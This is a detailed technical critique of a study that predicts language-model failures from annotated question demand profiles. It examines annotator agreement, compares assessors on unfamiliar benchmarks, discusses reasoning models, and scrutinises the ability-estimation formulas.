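An agreement of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks. The formula gives 0.83, well above the usual threshold, when two ratings of a question differ by one level, and 0.31 when they differ by two. If the researchers averaged this index over questions, GPT-4o could have reached 0.86 by matching the consensus on a fifth of the questions and missing by one level on the rest, or by matching on four fifths and missing by two levels on the rest.

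The index also makes agreement look better when the ratings cluster. Suppose two annotators ignore the questions and toss a coin for each one to choose between levels 3 and 4. They match half the time and otherwise differ by one level, so their average r_WG is 0.91. Most of the demands in these benchmarks cluster in the middle of the scale. The sampling reduced this problem by including every level, but could not remove it. On verbal expression, where GPT-4o had an agreement of 0.94, 28 of the 50 questions had the same combination of human and GPT-4o ratings. A chance-corrected measure, such as the weighted kappa that Wang and colleagues used for exam questions, would be a stricter test.

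To test whether GPT-4o's ratings depend on irrelevant details, the researchers also reshuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. Agreement between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.92, which they describe as near perfect. By the same formula, 0.92 is consistent with about half the ratings moving by one level. The weakest scale was everyday knowledge, at 0.74, even though the order of the options cannot change what a person needs to know. An average that low is possible only if some ratings moved by two levels or more. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs. Rating the same questions twice without reshuffling would measure that variation. Rewording the questions would be a harder test, since reshuffling leaves every word the same.

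### Where people and GPT-4o disagreed

The largest published disagreement between people and GPT-4o is over a question about the results of fertilization. The correct option mentions the fusion of sex cells and the start of cell division in the zygote. On knowledge of applied sciences, people rated the question 0 and GPT-4o rated it 4, the undergraduate level. Part of the gap may arise because the scales put biology under natural sciences and medicine under applied sciences, and a question about human reproduction could seem to belong to either. People apparently classified it as biology, while GPT-4o may have classified it as medicine.

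This was not an isolated case. People gave 22 of the 50 questions sampled for applied sciences a 0, and GPT-4o rated 10 of those above 0. Applied sciences also had the lowest agreement of any scale for GPT-4o. Errors on this scale matter more than most because it is the highest or joint-highest demand in 7,023 of the 16,108 questions, more than any other scale. If GPT-4o often counts natural science as applied science, some of those 7,023 questions are described wrongly. An assessor could still learn from a consistent mistake, but a person who used the profile to find out what a system lacks would be misled.

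Zhou and colleagues published six questions that GPT-4o rated higher than people did. GPT-4o answered three of them correctly, including the one about fertilization, and failed the other three. The researchers credit GPT-4o's ratings on the three it answered correctly because it rated them as easier than people did, and they count its ratings on the three it failed as annotation errors because people rated those higher. But in their table, GPT-4o's rating is higher than the human rating for all six questions. GPT-4o therefore overrated the three questions it could answer, while its higher ratings were the better forecast for the three it failed.

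One of the failures may be due to missing data rather than demand. The question refers to data on how the heat capacity of sulphur dioxide changes with temperature, but the published version doesn't include them. None of the 19 scales measures whether a question is missing data, which can make it impossible to answer at any level of ability.

The researchers also report finding no case among the 900 questions where people's rating was at least two levels above GPT-4o's. But their detailed results for everyday knowledge include such cases. Of the 13 questions that people put at level 3, GPT-4o put one at level 0 and another at level 1. The researchers probably missed these because they looked for disagreements only in each question's highest demand. If they used GPT-4o's ratings to decide which demand was highest, they would have tended to find ratings that GPT-4o set too high and miss those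 it set too low.

### Does GPT-4o misjudge the questions it fails?

GPT-4o was both an annotator and one of the 15 subject systems. If whatever made it fail a question also made it misjudge the question's demands, its ratings would be least reliable on the questions it fails, where an assessor depends on them most. To test this, Zhou and colleagues correlated its failures with the difference between its ratings and people's on each of the 18 scales. They describe the correlations as generally small, and the average is −0.06.

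The average is close to zero mainly because positive and negative values cancel out. The correlation was −0.35 for attention and scan, −0.34 for mind modelling, 0.29 for social sciences and 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 questions, a correlation beyond about 0.28 in either direction would occur by chance one time in 20. Five of the 18 correlations are beyond that, and chance alone would produce about one. So at least some of the associations are probably real, though 50 questions are too few to be confident about any one scale.

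The meaning of these figures depends on how discrepancy is defined. If it is the size of the gap between GPT-4o's rating and people's, the 0.38 means that GPT-4o more often failed the applied-science questions on which it disagreed with people, which would support the worry about using one model in both roles. If it is GPT-4o's rating minus people's, the 0.38 means that GPT-4o more often failed the questions it had rated as harder than people did, so its ratings would contain useful information that the human consensus lacked.

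Neither reading shows that poor ratings cause wrong answers, or the reverse. A question's true level could affect both, since harder questions produce more failures and may also be harder to rate. The correlations also cover only GPT-4o's failures, so we can't use them to judge whether its ratings suit the other 14 systems. When GPT-4o is the system being evaluated, the simplest precaution is to use a different model as the annotator.

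### Agreement and validity

Even perfect agreement would show only that people and GPT-4o apply the rubrics in the same way, not that the levels measure what they are supposed to measure. One published question describes a celebrity who is the subject of gossip. If she stays silent, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The test taker has to choose which of four statements must be true, the first being that she can't stop the gossip from damaging her reputation. People and GPT-4o both put this question at level 5 for mind modelling, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. By the intended definition of level 5, fewer than one person in 3,000 could answer it, which is hard to believe.

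Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange, and suggest that either both annotators were wrong or the scales missed something. The same problem appears in an example in the preprint, where they suggest that the Sally-Anne test may be at level 4 for mind modelling. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look. Most children pass this test by about age five, but level 4 is for tasks that at most 0.3% of people can do. On this scale at least, the levels seem to reflect how sophisticated a task sounds more than how many people can do it.

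The evidence is also limited because all five annotators co-wrote the paper and may have shared an understanding of the rubrics that the wording does not fully convey. Someone working only from the text might agree with them less. The human consensus is probably weakest at the highest levels, where some questions were beyond the annotators' expertise.

An annotator might also let a general impression of a question's difficulty influence its ratings on every scale. Agreement could still be high, because people and models may share that impression, but the profile would be little more than one difficulty score repeated 18 times. Giving each rubric its own prompt reduces this risk. The correlations between the scales are mostly low or moderate, which also suggests that the ratings reflect more than a general impression. The exception is the conceptualisation, learning and abstraction scale,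 which correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. The researchers consider two scales distinct if someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other, which is still possible when the correlation is 0.8. But if such questions are rare in the data, an assessor has little chance to learn which of the two demands causes failures.

The researchers argue that good predictions would further support the rubrics. Such predictions would show that the ratings are useful, but not that each one measures the ability it is named after, since a mislabeled scale can still predict failure. A more direct test would be to change one demand at a time. For example, a researcher could add distracting sentences to a word problem and check that the ratings for attention and relevant information rise while the formal knowledge rating stays the same.

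### Rare demands and the top of the scale

Some scales have very little data. Mind modelling is the highest or joint-highest demand in only 343 of the 16,108 questions, and verbal expression in only 290, because the chosen benchmarks left out tasks that require long written answers and included few about social situations. An assessor trained on these questions therefore learns little about how a system handles an angry customer or writes a long report. The human check of these scales is similarly limited, because it may include only three questions at a given level.

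The rubrics stop at 5+, so for now an annotator has to give the same 5 to everything that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 people can do. People and GPT-4o gave a 5 to a medical exam question about which manual technique suits a patient whose cancer has spread to her bones, and to a problem that asks for a proof about polynomials and perfect squares. GPT-4o got the medical question right and the mathematical one wrong. The assessor can distinguish these two questions because their 5s are on different scales, but it could not distinguish an ordinary graduate problem from an unsolved one in the same field. The scales have no upper limit in principle, and Zhou and colleagues argue that adding questions at level 7 or 8 for more powerful systems would hardly change the ability estimates of older ones.

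This gets worse as systems improve. The strongest subject in the study, o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Suppose a newer system is tested on 1,000 questions and correctly answers all 900 below level 5 and half of the 100 at level 5. An assessor that knew only each question's highest level would have an AUROC of 0.97 overall, but 0.5 on the 100 hardest questions, where all the failures are. An assessor can therefore score well overall even when the description no longer distinguishes the hardest questions from one another. Other demands in the profile would help somewhat, but only if they were not also at the top of their scales.

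The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers to extend the rubrics with new levels and dimensions. Writing them will be difficult because annotators have to recognise differences between tasks that almost nobody can do. The human-based definition of the levels also stops working by level 10, which would require a sample of ten billion people, more than are alive.

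## Which description predicts failure best?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared three kinds of description on the same tests. On familiar questions, assessors ranked successes above failures about equally well whether they used the demand profile or the raw text. On new benchmarks, the profile did better for all 15 subject systems, but only slightly better for those that reason at length before answering, as leading systems now generally do.

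### Three assessors on the same questions

For each subject system, the researchers fitted three assessors to its results on the 16,108 questions, which come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks:

- a random forest that received the demand profile (18 levels and the unguessability percentage)
- a random forest that received the average GloVe vector of the words in the question
- a LLaMA-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on the text of the question

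The table gives the averages over the 15 systems.

| Measure and test | Demand profile | GloVe embedding | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, in-distribution | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| ECE, in-distribution | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ECE, new tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| ECE, new benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

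These averages give more weight to more accurate systems. If system m answers a share aₘ of the questions correctly, its weight is

wₘ = aₘ / Σⱼ aⱼ

OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% correctly, so it has a weight of 10.9%. Babbage-002, a small OpenAI model that answered 10.2% correctly, has a weight of 1.3%. The researchers chose this weighting because stronger systems better represent what people use now and will use soon.

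With equal weights, the profile would still come first on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.683 for the fine-tuned model and 0.522 for GloVe. GloVe's weighted average is below 0.5 because GloVe did worst on the strongest systems, which get more weight.

### A tie on familiar questions

In the in-distribution test, the fine-tuned assessor had the higher AUROC for ten systems and the profile for four, with one tie. The four systems for which the profile did better were all fairly accurate and included GPT-4o and o1, so the weighting brings the two averages together. Most of the differences were below 0.01.

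The profile's 19 numbers therefore retain about as much useful information for this test as an eight-billion-parameter model can extract from the full text. Some of that information may be about a question's source. For example, a question that has ten options and requires a high level of legal knowledge probably comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. A random forest can learn this kind of shortcut from a profile as well as from words.

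The two assessors differ more clearly in calibration. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 41% of the questions correctly, but the fine-tuned assessor gave it at least a 90% chance of success on 1,170 questions, while the profile assessor did so on only 92, according to calibration plots in Zhou and colleagues' supplement to the *Nature* article. Despite its more extreme predictions, the fine-tuned assessor ranked the questions only about as well as the profile assessor, with an AUROC of 0.817 compared with 0.811, and its ECE was 0.052 compared with 0.007.

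Because rescaling could probably remove much of this gap, it is weaker evidence for demand profiles than the difference in AUROC on unfamiliar questions.

### Unfamiliar questions

The profile's AUROC was 0.022 higher than the fine-tuned assessor's on new tasks, where it did better for 13 of the 15 systems, and 0.055 higher on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, for example, the profile's AUROC was 0.882 on familiar questions, 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned assessor's fell more, from 0.879 to 0.831 and 0.740.

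The likely reason is overfitting to the training benchmarks, which Pacchiardi and colleagues also suspected in their results. A level of 4 for logical reasoning means roughly the same in chemistry and in law, so what the assessor learns about it in one benchmark is more likely to hold in another.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the study, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the LLaMA model, but these are for familiar (in-distribution) tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.826 and 0.818.

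GPT-4o was the most predictable system for all three assessors. It was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.1-8B annotated the demands instead of GPT-4o, which suggests that the result isn't just due to GPT-4o rating questions according to its own weaknesses. The filter based on the grading of GPT-4o's answers may also have contributed, because it removed doubtful marks for GPT-4o but could leave them for the other 14 systems.

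### How an embedding can do worse than chance

GloVe's AUROC on new benchmarks was below 0.5 for the seven most accurate systems, and as low as 0.389 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. Even an assessor that has learned nothing can score below the expected 0.5 when whole benchmarks are held out.

Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of the questions in one benchmark and 50% of the questions in another of equal size. An assessor ignores the questions and always predicts the average success rate in its training data. When the researcher holds out the easy benchmark, the assessor trains only on the hard one, so it predicts 50% for every easy question. When the researcher holds out the hard benchmark, the assessor predicts 90% for every hard question. Pooling the two sets of predictions gives an AUROC of 0.26.

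With 20 benchmarks, the predictions would be much closer together. But removing an easy benchmark still lowers the average of the rest, and AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. An assessor with a weak description makes predictions close to the training average, so this effect lowers its AUROC most.

Whether this happened depends on how the researchers combined their results. They pooled predictions in the in-distribution test, since the calibration plots cover all 16,108 questions for each system. If they also pooled them on new benchmarks, part of GloVe's score reflects the design of the test, and the profile's lead over GloVe is exaggerated. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe had an AUROC of 0.689 for Babbage-002 in the same test. Misleading associations between topic and success probably also contributed. Computing the AUROC within each held-out benchmark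 and then averaging would remove the effect of pooling.

### Which parts of the profile matter?

Zhou and colleagues also fitted assessors to parts of the profile, to profiles from other annotators and to simpler descriptions, including two existing taxonomies. Bloom's educational taxonomy sorts tasks into six levels, from recalling knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's taxonomy has six categories of work that people give to language models, such as summarising and retrieving information.

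The supplement has two sets of results for these simpler descriptions on unfamiliar questions, and their labels appear to be swapped. It cites the full profile's AUROC as 0.811 beside the set labelled as new benchmarks, which matches the preprint's result for new tasks. It cites 0.747 beside the set labelled as new tasks, which matches the preprint's result for new benchmarks. The table below corrects the labels and uses the supplement's figures for the full profile, which are within 0.001 of the preprint's. Every row is a random forest unless marked otherwise.

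| Description | AUROC, in-distribution | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks | ECE, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full profile, 19 numbers** | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 | 0.038 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| Six most important scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.056 |
| All except the three extraneous scales | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.042 |
| Only the three extraneous scales | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 | 0.089 |
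| Full profile, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.059 |
| Full profile, one assessor for all 15 systems | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.049 |
| Full profile, annotated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 | 0.042 |
| Full profile, annotated by LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 | 0.042 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.090 |
| One difficulty rating with a rubric | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.660 | 0.082 |
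| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 | 0.095 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and a difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 | 0.066 |
| Miller and Tang's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 | 0.089 |
| Miller and Tang's taxonomy and a difficulty rating | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.061 |

Six of the 19 numbers were almost enough for ranking questions from new benchmarks. The six cover calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. The researchers chose them by permutation importance, which means shuffling one scale's values among the questions and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Adding the other 13 raised the AUROC by 0.027 on familiar questions and new tasks but by only 0.005 on new benchmarks. It improved calibration more, lowering the ECE on new benchmarks from 0.056 to 0.038.

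The score of 0.742 for the six scales may be slightly too favourable. The importances used to choose the scales came from assessors trained on all 20 benchmarks, so results from the held-out benchmarks influenced the choice. A stricter test would choose the six scales again each time benchmarks are held out, using only the training benchmarks.

The best six scales also differ between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most important scale for the LLaMA models but was not in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. Spatio-physical reasoning was in the top five for the DeepSeek models but not in the top ten for the LLaMA models. A developer who wants a short profile for a new kind of system therefore can't assume that the same six scales will work best.

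When the researchers added scales in order of importance, the AUROC on unfamiliar questions stopped improving after about eight. They suggest the forest may have started to overfit, and that a larger training set might delay this. When they added scales in random order, each one still helped, though by less and less.

The three extraneous scales measure no ability or knowledge, yet on familiar questions they predicted failure slightly better than a difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that many benchmarks are hard partly for the wrong reasons, such as combining many easy steps into one question. The scales may instead help the forest identify which benchmark a question comes from, since questions in a benchmark often have the same number of options and similar lengths. The drop to 0.644 on new benchmarks fits that explanation, although benchmarks may also differ in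 how much these properties matter. The profile lost between 0.011 and 0.016 without the three scales, so most of its predictive power doesn't depend on them.

The logistic regression shows how much the assessor gains from combinations of demands. It predicts the log odds of success from a weighted sum of the 19 numbers dₖ:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = w₀ + Σₖ wₖ dₖ

In a logistic regression, each extra level of formal knowledge changes the log odds by the same amount, whatever else the question requires. A random forest can learn that missing knowledge matters less when the answer is easy to guess. This flexibility raised the AUROC by 0.030 to 0.037, although the researchers didn't tune the logistic regression.

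The assessor for all 15 systems received the system's name along with the profile. It had 15 times as many results to learn from but did no better. The extra results came from different systems answering the same questions, so they added no new combinations of demands.

### One rating against 19 numbers

The simplest description in the table is GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. The full profile scored 0.109 higher than this rating on familiar questions and 0.107 higher on new tasks, but only 0.048 higher on new benchmarks. From familiar questions to new benchmarks, the rating's score fell by only 0.030, while the profile's fell by 0.091 and the fine-tuned assessor's by 0.148. The assessor scored 0.692 on new benchmarks, slightly below the rating.

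The rating has only five possible values, so an assessor can learn little from it that is specific to a benchmark. A forest must also predict the same success rate for every question with the same rating. On familiar questions, it needs only to learn the average success rate for each rating, which explains the very low ECE of 0.001. On new benchmarks, the ECE rose to 0.090, more than twice the profile's. The same rating therefore seems to correspond to different success rates in different benchmarks, even when the order of the ratings is still informative.

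A single difficulty score can probably do better than this. A scale from 1 to 5 is coarse, and Xiong and colleagues got better rankings of human difficulty by having models compare pairs of questions. Adding a rubric for general difficulty lowered the AUROC in all three tests, so more detailed instructions alone are not enough.

The two taxonomies did worse than the rating, which shows that dividing tasks into categories is not enough either. Miller and Tang's categories describe the kind of work a person wants done, so one category can include both easy and hard questions. On new benchmarks, Bloom's taxonomy had an AUROC of 0.502 for o1, no better than chance. Both taxonomies are weak baselines because nobody designed them to predict failure. The eleven meta-features that Moros-Daval and colleagues used in 2024 would have been a tougher comparison, since they also measure how much of a given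 property a question has.

### Systems that reason at length

The averages hide a large difference between two groups of subject systems. Six of the 15 were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They were o1, o1-mini and four smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. The other nine also wrote out some steps because the researchers prompted them to, but their whole response was limited to 2,000 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models.

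The table shows each group's average score on new benchmarks, calculated from the systems' published scores with equal weight for each system.

| Description | Mean AUROC, nine other systems | Mean AUROC, six reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.768 | 0.702 |
| Six most important scales | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Full profile, logistic regression | 0.762 | 0.646 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.685 | 0.687 |
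| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| GloVe embedding | 0.556 | 0.471 |

For the nine other systems, the profile was clearly the best description, leading both the rating and the fine-tuned assessor by about 0.08. For the reasoning models, it led the rating by 0.015 and the fine-tuned assessor by 0.024. The rating did slightly better than the full profile for the two largest DeepSeek models.

For any one system, the uncertainty is larger than these leads. For o1, the profile had an AUROC of 0.710 with GPT-4o's annotations and 0.673 with DeepSeek-V3's, while the fine-tuned assessor had 0.704. The group average stays at about 0.70 with either annotator.

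On familiar questions, the profile predicted failure about as well for the reasoning models (average AUROC 0.829) as for the others (0.822). The reasoning models ran at settings that make their output more random, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, because it would have affected familiar questions too.

Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. The best systems answered many questions correctly even at level 5, so the assessor had few examples of demands beyond their abilities. This explanation fits o1 better than it fits the smallest DeepSeek model, which failed about two thirds of the questions, giving its assessor plenty of failures to learn from. Another possible explanation is that long reasoning changes how demands combine. The logistic regression did nearly as well as the forest for the nine other systems but much worse for the reasoning models, so a simple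 sum of demands seems to be a poor guide to the reasoning models' failures.

This matters for anyone applying the results to current systems, because the six reasoning models are the closest to them in design. They are still much weaker than current systems. The researchers ran o1 at its lowest reasoning effort, and the four DeepSeek models have only 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The benchmarks date from the same period as the models, and the researchers left out any on which models at the level of GPT-4 already scored 75% or more. A system that answered 97% of these questions correctly would fail only about 480, which would give an assessor few failures to learn from.

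### Was the comparison fair?

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than LLaMA-3.1-8B, and it reasoned about each question before rating its demands. The profile's lead over the fine-tuned assessor could therefore come from the stronger model as well as from the description.

The results with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the annotator help separate the two. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict success from the text. They also gave its instruction-following version the 18 rubrics and passed the resulting ratings to a random forest.

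| LLaMA-3.1-8B's role | AUROC, in-distribution | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Annotator of demands | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

On new benchmarks, the demand profile still did better, by 0.022. On new tasks, the fine-tuned model did better, so the profile's lead there depended on having a stronger annotator. An engineer who can only run a small model would have good reason to use the demand profile for new benchmarks and a model fine-tuned on the text for the rest. If a stronger model is available, a fair comparison would fine-tune that model on the text too.

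The GloVe baseline, which dates from 2014, is weaker still. A modern sentence embedding would almost certainly do better on familiar questions. It might not do better on unfamiliar ones, since the OpenAI embeddings that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested often did worse there than simpler methods. Demand profiles beat GloVe by a wide margin, but that is weak evidence that they would beat embeddings in general.

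All these scores also come from one research team and one set of questions. Microsoft says the annotations are available on GitHub, so other teams could check the scores and add their own baselines without repeating the annotation.

### Twenty benchmarks are not many

The new-benchmark test depends more on the number of benchmarks than on the total of 16,108 questions, and the benchmarks vary widely in size. MMLU-Pro has 5,431 questions, while the Language benchmark has 29. Holding out MMLU-Pro removes about a third of the results and most of the questions on subjects such as history and psychology. Poor predictions for this benchmark alone could noticeably lower the overall score.

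Some of the new benchmarks may also be similar to ones the assessor trained on. The 20 benchmarks come from only nine sources, and six of the 20 belong to TimeBench, a collection about dates and the order of events. When the researchers hold out one of these six, the assessor may still have trained on the other five. Holding out all the benchmarks from one source would be a harder test for every description, and probably hardest for those based on text.

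Zhou and colleagues attribute the profile's own decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in the training data's coverage. The chemistry benchmark's demands, for instance, hardly overlap with those of the other benchmarks, so a forest trained without it has to predict outcomes for combinations of demands that were rare in its training data. They suggest that training data with better coverage could restore the AUROC on new benchmarks to the in-distribution level.

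That is a hypothesis, and full coverage isn't feasible. With six levels on each of 18 scales, there are about 100 trillion possible profiles. Most would never occur, and a forest doesn't need an example of each, but 16,108 questions still cover very few of them. The six most important scales do nearly as well as the full profile on new benchmarks, possibly because they have far fewer combinations to cover. One of the six is the unguessability percentage, and the other five, with six levels each, allow only 7,776 combinations. Adding benchmarks one at a time and checking whether the AUROC on the remaining ones keeps rising would test the hypothesis directly.

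Coverage is also a problem within benchmarks. The researchers found that five of the 20, including TimeQA and Date Arithmetic, have low demands throughout. A profile can show that such a benchmark is easy, but it does little to identify the few questions a system will fail. A company whose requests are all of one kind should therefore expect an AUROC below 0.747, unless their demands vary widely.

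### What each description costs

Fitting the random forest to demand profiles took four seconds per subject system on a laptop processor. The GloVe forest took 160 seconds, and the fine-tuned assessor took 300 hours on one V100, an older data-centre chip. For all 15 systems, the assessor's time adds up to 4,500 hours, or more than six months on a single chip.

The four seconds don't include the time GPT-4o took to produce its 289,944 ratings. The training questions need to be rated only once, because the same profiles work for every subject system. A developer can reuse the ratings for each new version of a system, run that version on the questions and fit a new forest in seconds. Fine-tuning would take another 300 hours for each version.

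The fine-tuned assessor needs the least computation in use, because it processes each new request only once and writes no text. For each request, the full profile needs 18 calls to the annotator, the six-scale profile needs five (unguessability needs none), and the single difficulty rating needs one.

For a system that receives many kinds of unfamiliar request, the six scales seem to offer the best trade-off. They need 13 fewer calls than the full profile's 18 and lower AUROC by 0.005 on new benchmarks, though their calibration is somewhat worse. The saving is harder to justify when requests resemble the training questions, because AUROC then falls by 0.027. Keeping all 18 rubrics but switching to a cheaper annotator, LLaMA-3.1-8B, lowered AUROC more, by 0.035 on familiar questions, 0.047 on new tasks and 0.033 on new benchmarks.

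## When does a demand profile explain a failure?

A demand profile can predict a failure without explaining it. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues go further and claim that comparing a question's demands with a system's abilities gives a causal explanation of the result. Microsoft likewise says the method links performance to a model's specific strengths and weaknesses. This explanation is convincing if one demand is well above the system's ability, the others are well below, and lowering that one demand turns the failure into a success. Zhou and colleagues compare different questions, so their evidence is mostly about how demands compare with abilities, and they have little evidence of what would happen if a demand changed.

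### From test results to an ability

The comparison needs an ability profile, which lists the system's estimated ability on each of the 18 scales. Estimating ability in natural science, for example, by grouping all the questions by their natural science level and comparing success rates can be misleading. A question at level 2 for natural science may also need level 5 mathematics, and the system may fail on the mathematics.

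Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher. For example, they count a question at level 2 for identifying relevant information because none of its other demands exceeds 2. They leave out two other questions also at level 2 on that scale, because another demand reaches 3 in one and 5 in the other. For natural science, this rule keeps 3,785 of the 16,108 questions: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5.

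They then calculate the success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, called a characteristic curve:

P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d − a)))

Here a is the level at which the system succeeds half the time, and s is how steeply success falls around that level. For LLaMA-3.1-405B on natural science, a is 4.3, so the model fails about half the questions at that level and some easier ones.

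Every level with at least 100 questions has the same weight in the fit, so the estimate hardly depends on how many questions each level has. The LLaMA model answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would lower that average to below 40% but leave the curve and the ability of 4.3 unchanged. The estimate also doesn't depend on other systems' results, unlike difficulties and abilities from item response theory.

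The fit includes one invented data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the total weight. This point has little effect on a steep curve, which is already near zero at level 20. But suppose a strong system succeeds on 80% of questions at level 3 and 75% at level 5. A curve through those two points would reach 50% only at about level 12.6 and would still be at 26% at level 20, so the invented point would make the estimate much lower. Abilities above 5 are extrapolations, and for flat curves they depend heavily on the invented point.

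In the end, Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which for this curve is

ability = (1/s) ln(1 + exp(s·a))

The area is almost equal to a when the curve starts near 100%. But a weak system with a = 1 and s = 0.5 succeeds half the time at level 1, while the area, which would be its published ability, is 1.95. The usual reading of ability as the level of 50% success is therefore wrong for the weakest systems.

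### Two levels short on one ability

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the causal claim with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the system's second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. In their supplement, they turn the comparison into probabilities with the standard logistic function σ(a − d), which is the curve above with s fixed at 1.

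| Scale | Ability a | Demand d | a − d | σ(a − d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

Whether these four numbers predict failure depends on how they are combined. The last column of the next table shows the effect of rewriting the question to lower demand B from 4 to 2.

| Rule | Predicted success | Predicted success with demand B at 2 |
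|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Minimum | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Generalised mean, r = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The product treats the demands as independent and requires the system to meet all of them, while the minimum counts only the demand the system handles worst. Both predict failure. The three means let strengths make up for the weakness, and all of them put success above 50%. The five methods also predict different gains from the rewrite, ranging from 10 percentage points under the arithmetic mean to 38 under the minimum. The causal explanation in the example therefore assumes that strengths can't make up for the weakness.

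That assumption is reasonable for some tasks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person, where a good ear for voices can make up for a poor memory for faces because either is enough. But if a question requires both a legal rule and a long deduction, skill at deduction can't make up for not knowing the rule.

### A formula in place of a trained assessor

The supplement tests an assessor that combines the abilities and demands by formula, without training a classifier. It takes a generalised mean of the 18 logistic terms and a nineteenth term for guessing:

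S = [ (1/19) ( Σᵢ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + ((100 − UG)/100)^r ) ]^(1/r)

UG is the unguessability percentage. The mean is arithmetic when r = 1, approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as r becomes very negative.

Of the three settings in the supplement, r = 0.25 did best, with an average AUROC of 0.757. This is well below the trained forest's 0.839 on familiar questions but good for such a simple formula. The same formula did worse with the two older taxonomies, scoring 0.700 with Bloom's and 0.671 with Miller and Tang's. The supplement describes no held-out questions for this test, so the abilities were probably estimated from the same questions used to test the formula. This likely raises the score only slightly because so few numbers are fitted, but the 0.757 isn't comparable with scores on new benchmarks.

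The formula also poorly expresses the idea that a missing ability causes failure. Suppose a question makes only one demand, and the system falls two levels short of it. On the other 17 scales, the system's ability is 4 and the question's demand is 0. The geometric mean of the 18 logistic terms is 0.87, so the formula predicts success, an overestimate that AUROC does not penalise.

The worked example shows a related flaw. The question's demand on scale A is zero, so that scale should not affect the forecast, but the system's low ability there still gives a term of 0.73, which lowers the forecast.

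### The unguessable question

The guessing term has a larger problem. A good open-ended question has an unguessability of 100, so its term is (100 − 100)/100, or zero. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so the formula as printed, with r = 0, gives every such question no chance of success, however capable the system is.

The published results suggest that this affected the test. The table compares the three settings and gives the highest prediction each allows for an unguessable question.

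| r | AUROC, average | ECE, average | ECE, o1 | ECE, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Highest prediction if unguessable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.738 | 0.206 | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.757 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.203 | 0.95 |

Predictions of zero would barely affect calibration for a weak system, which fails most open-ended questions anyway, but would greatly worsen it for o1, the most accurate of the 15 systems. The ECEs fit that pattern. The program may have replaced the zeros with a small number, but even 0.001 would lower the geometric mean by about 30%.

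Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC at r = 0 to too much emphasis on the weakest abilities. The zeros could also explain it, because questions with identical predictions can't be ranked against each other. Zhou and colleagues report no results for negative values of r, where the formula approaches the minimum. So the comparison is weak evidence about whether strengths compensate for weaknesses, and the causal example depends on whether they do.

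A standard correction from item response theory would keep guessing out of the mean:

P = g + (1 − g)S

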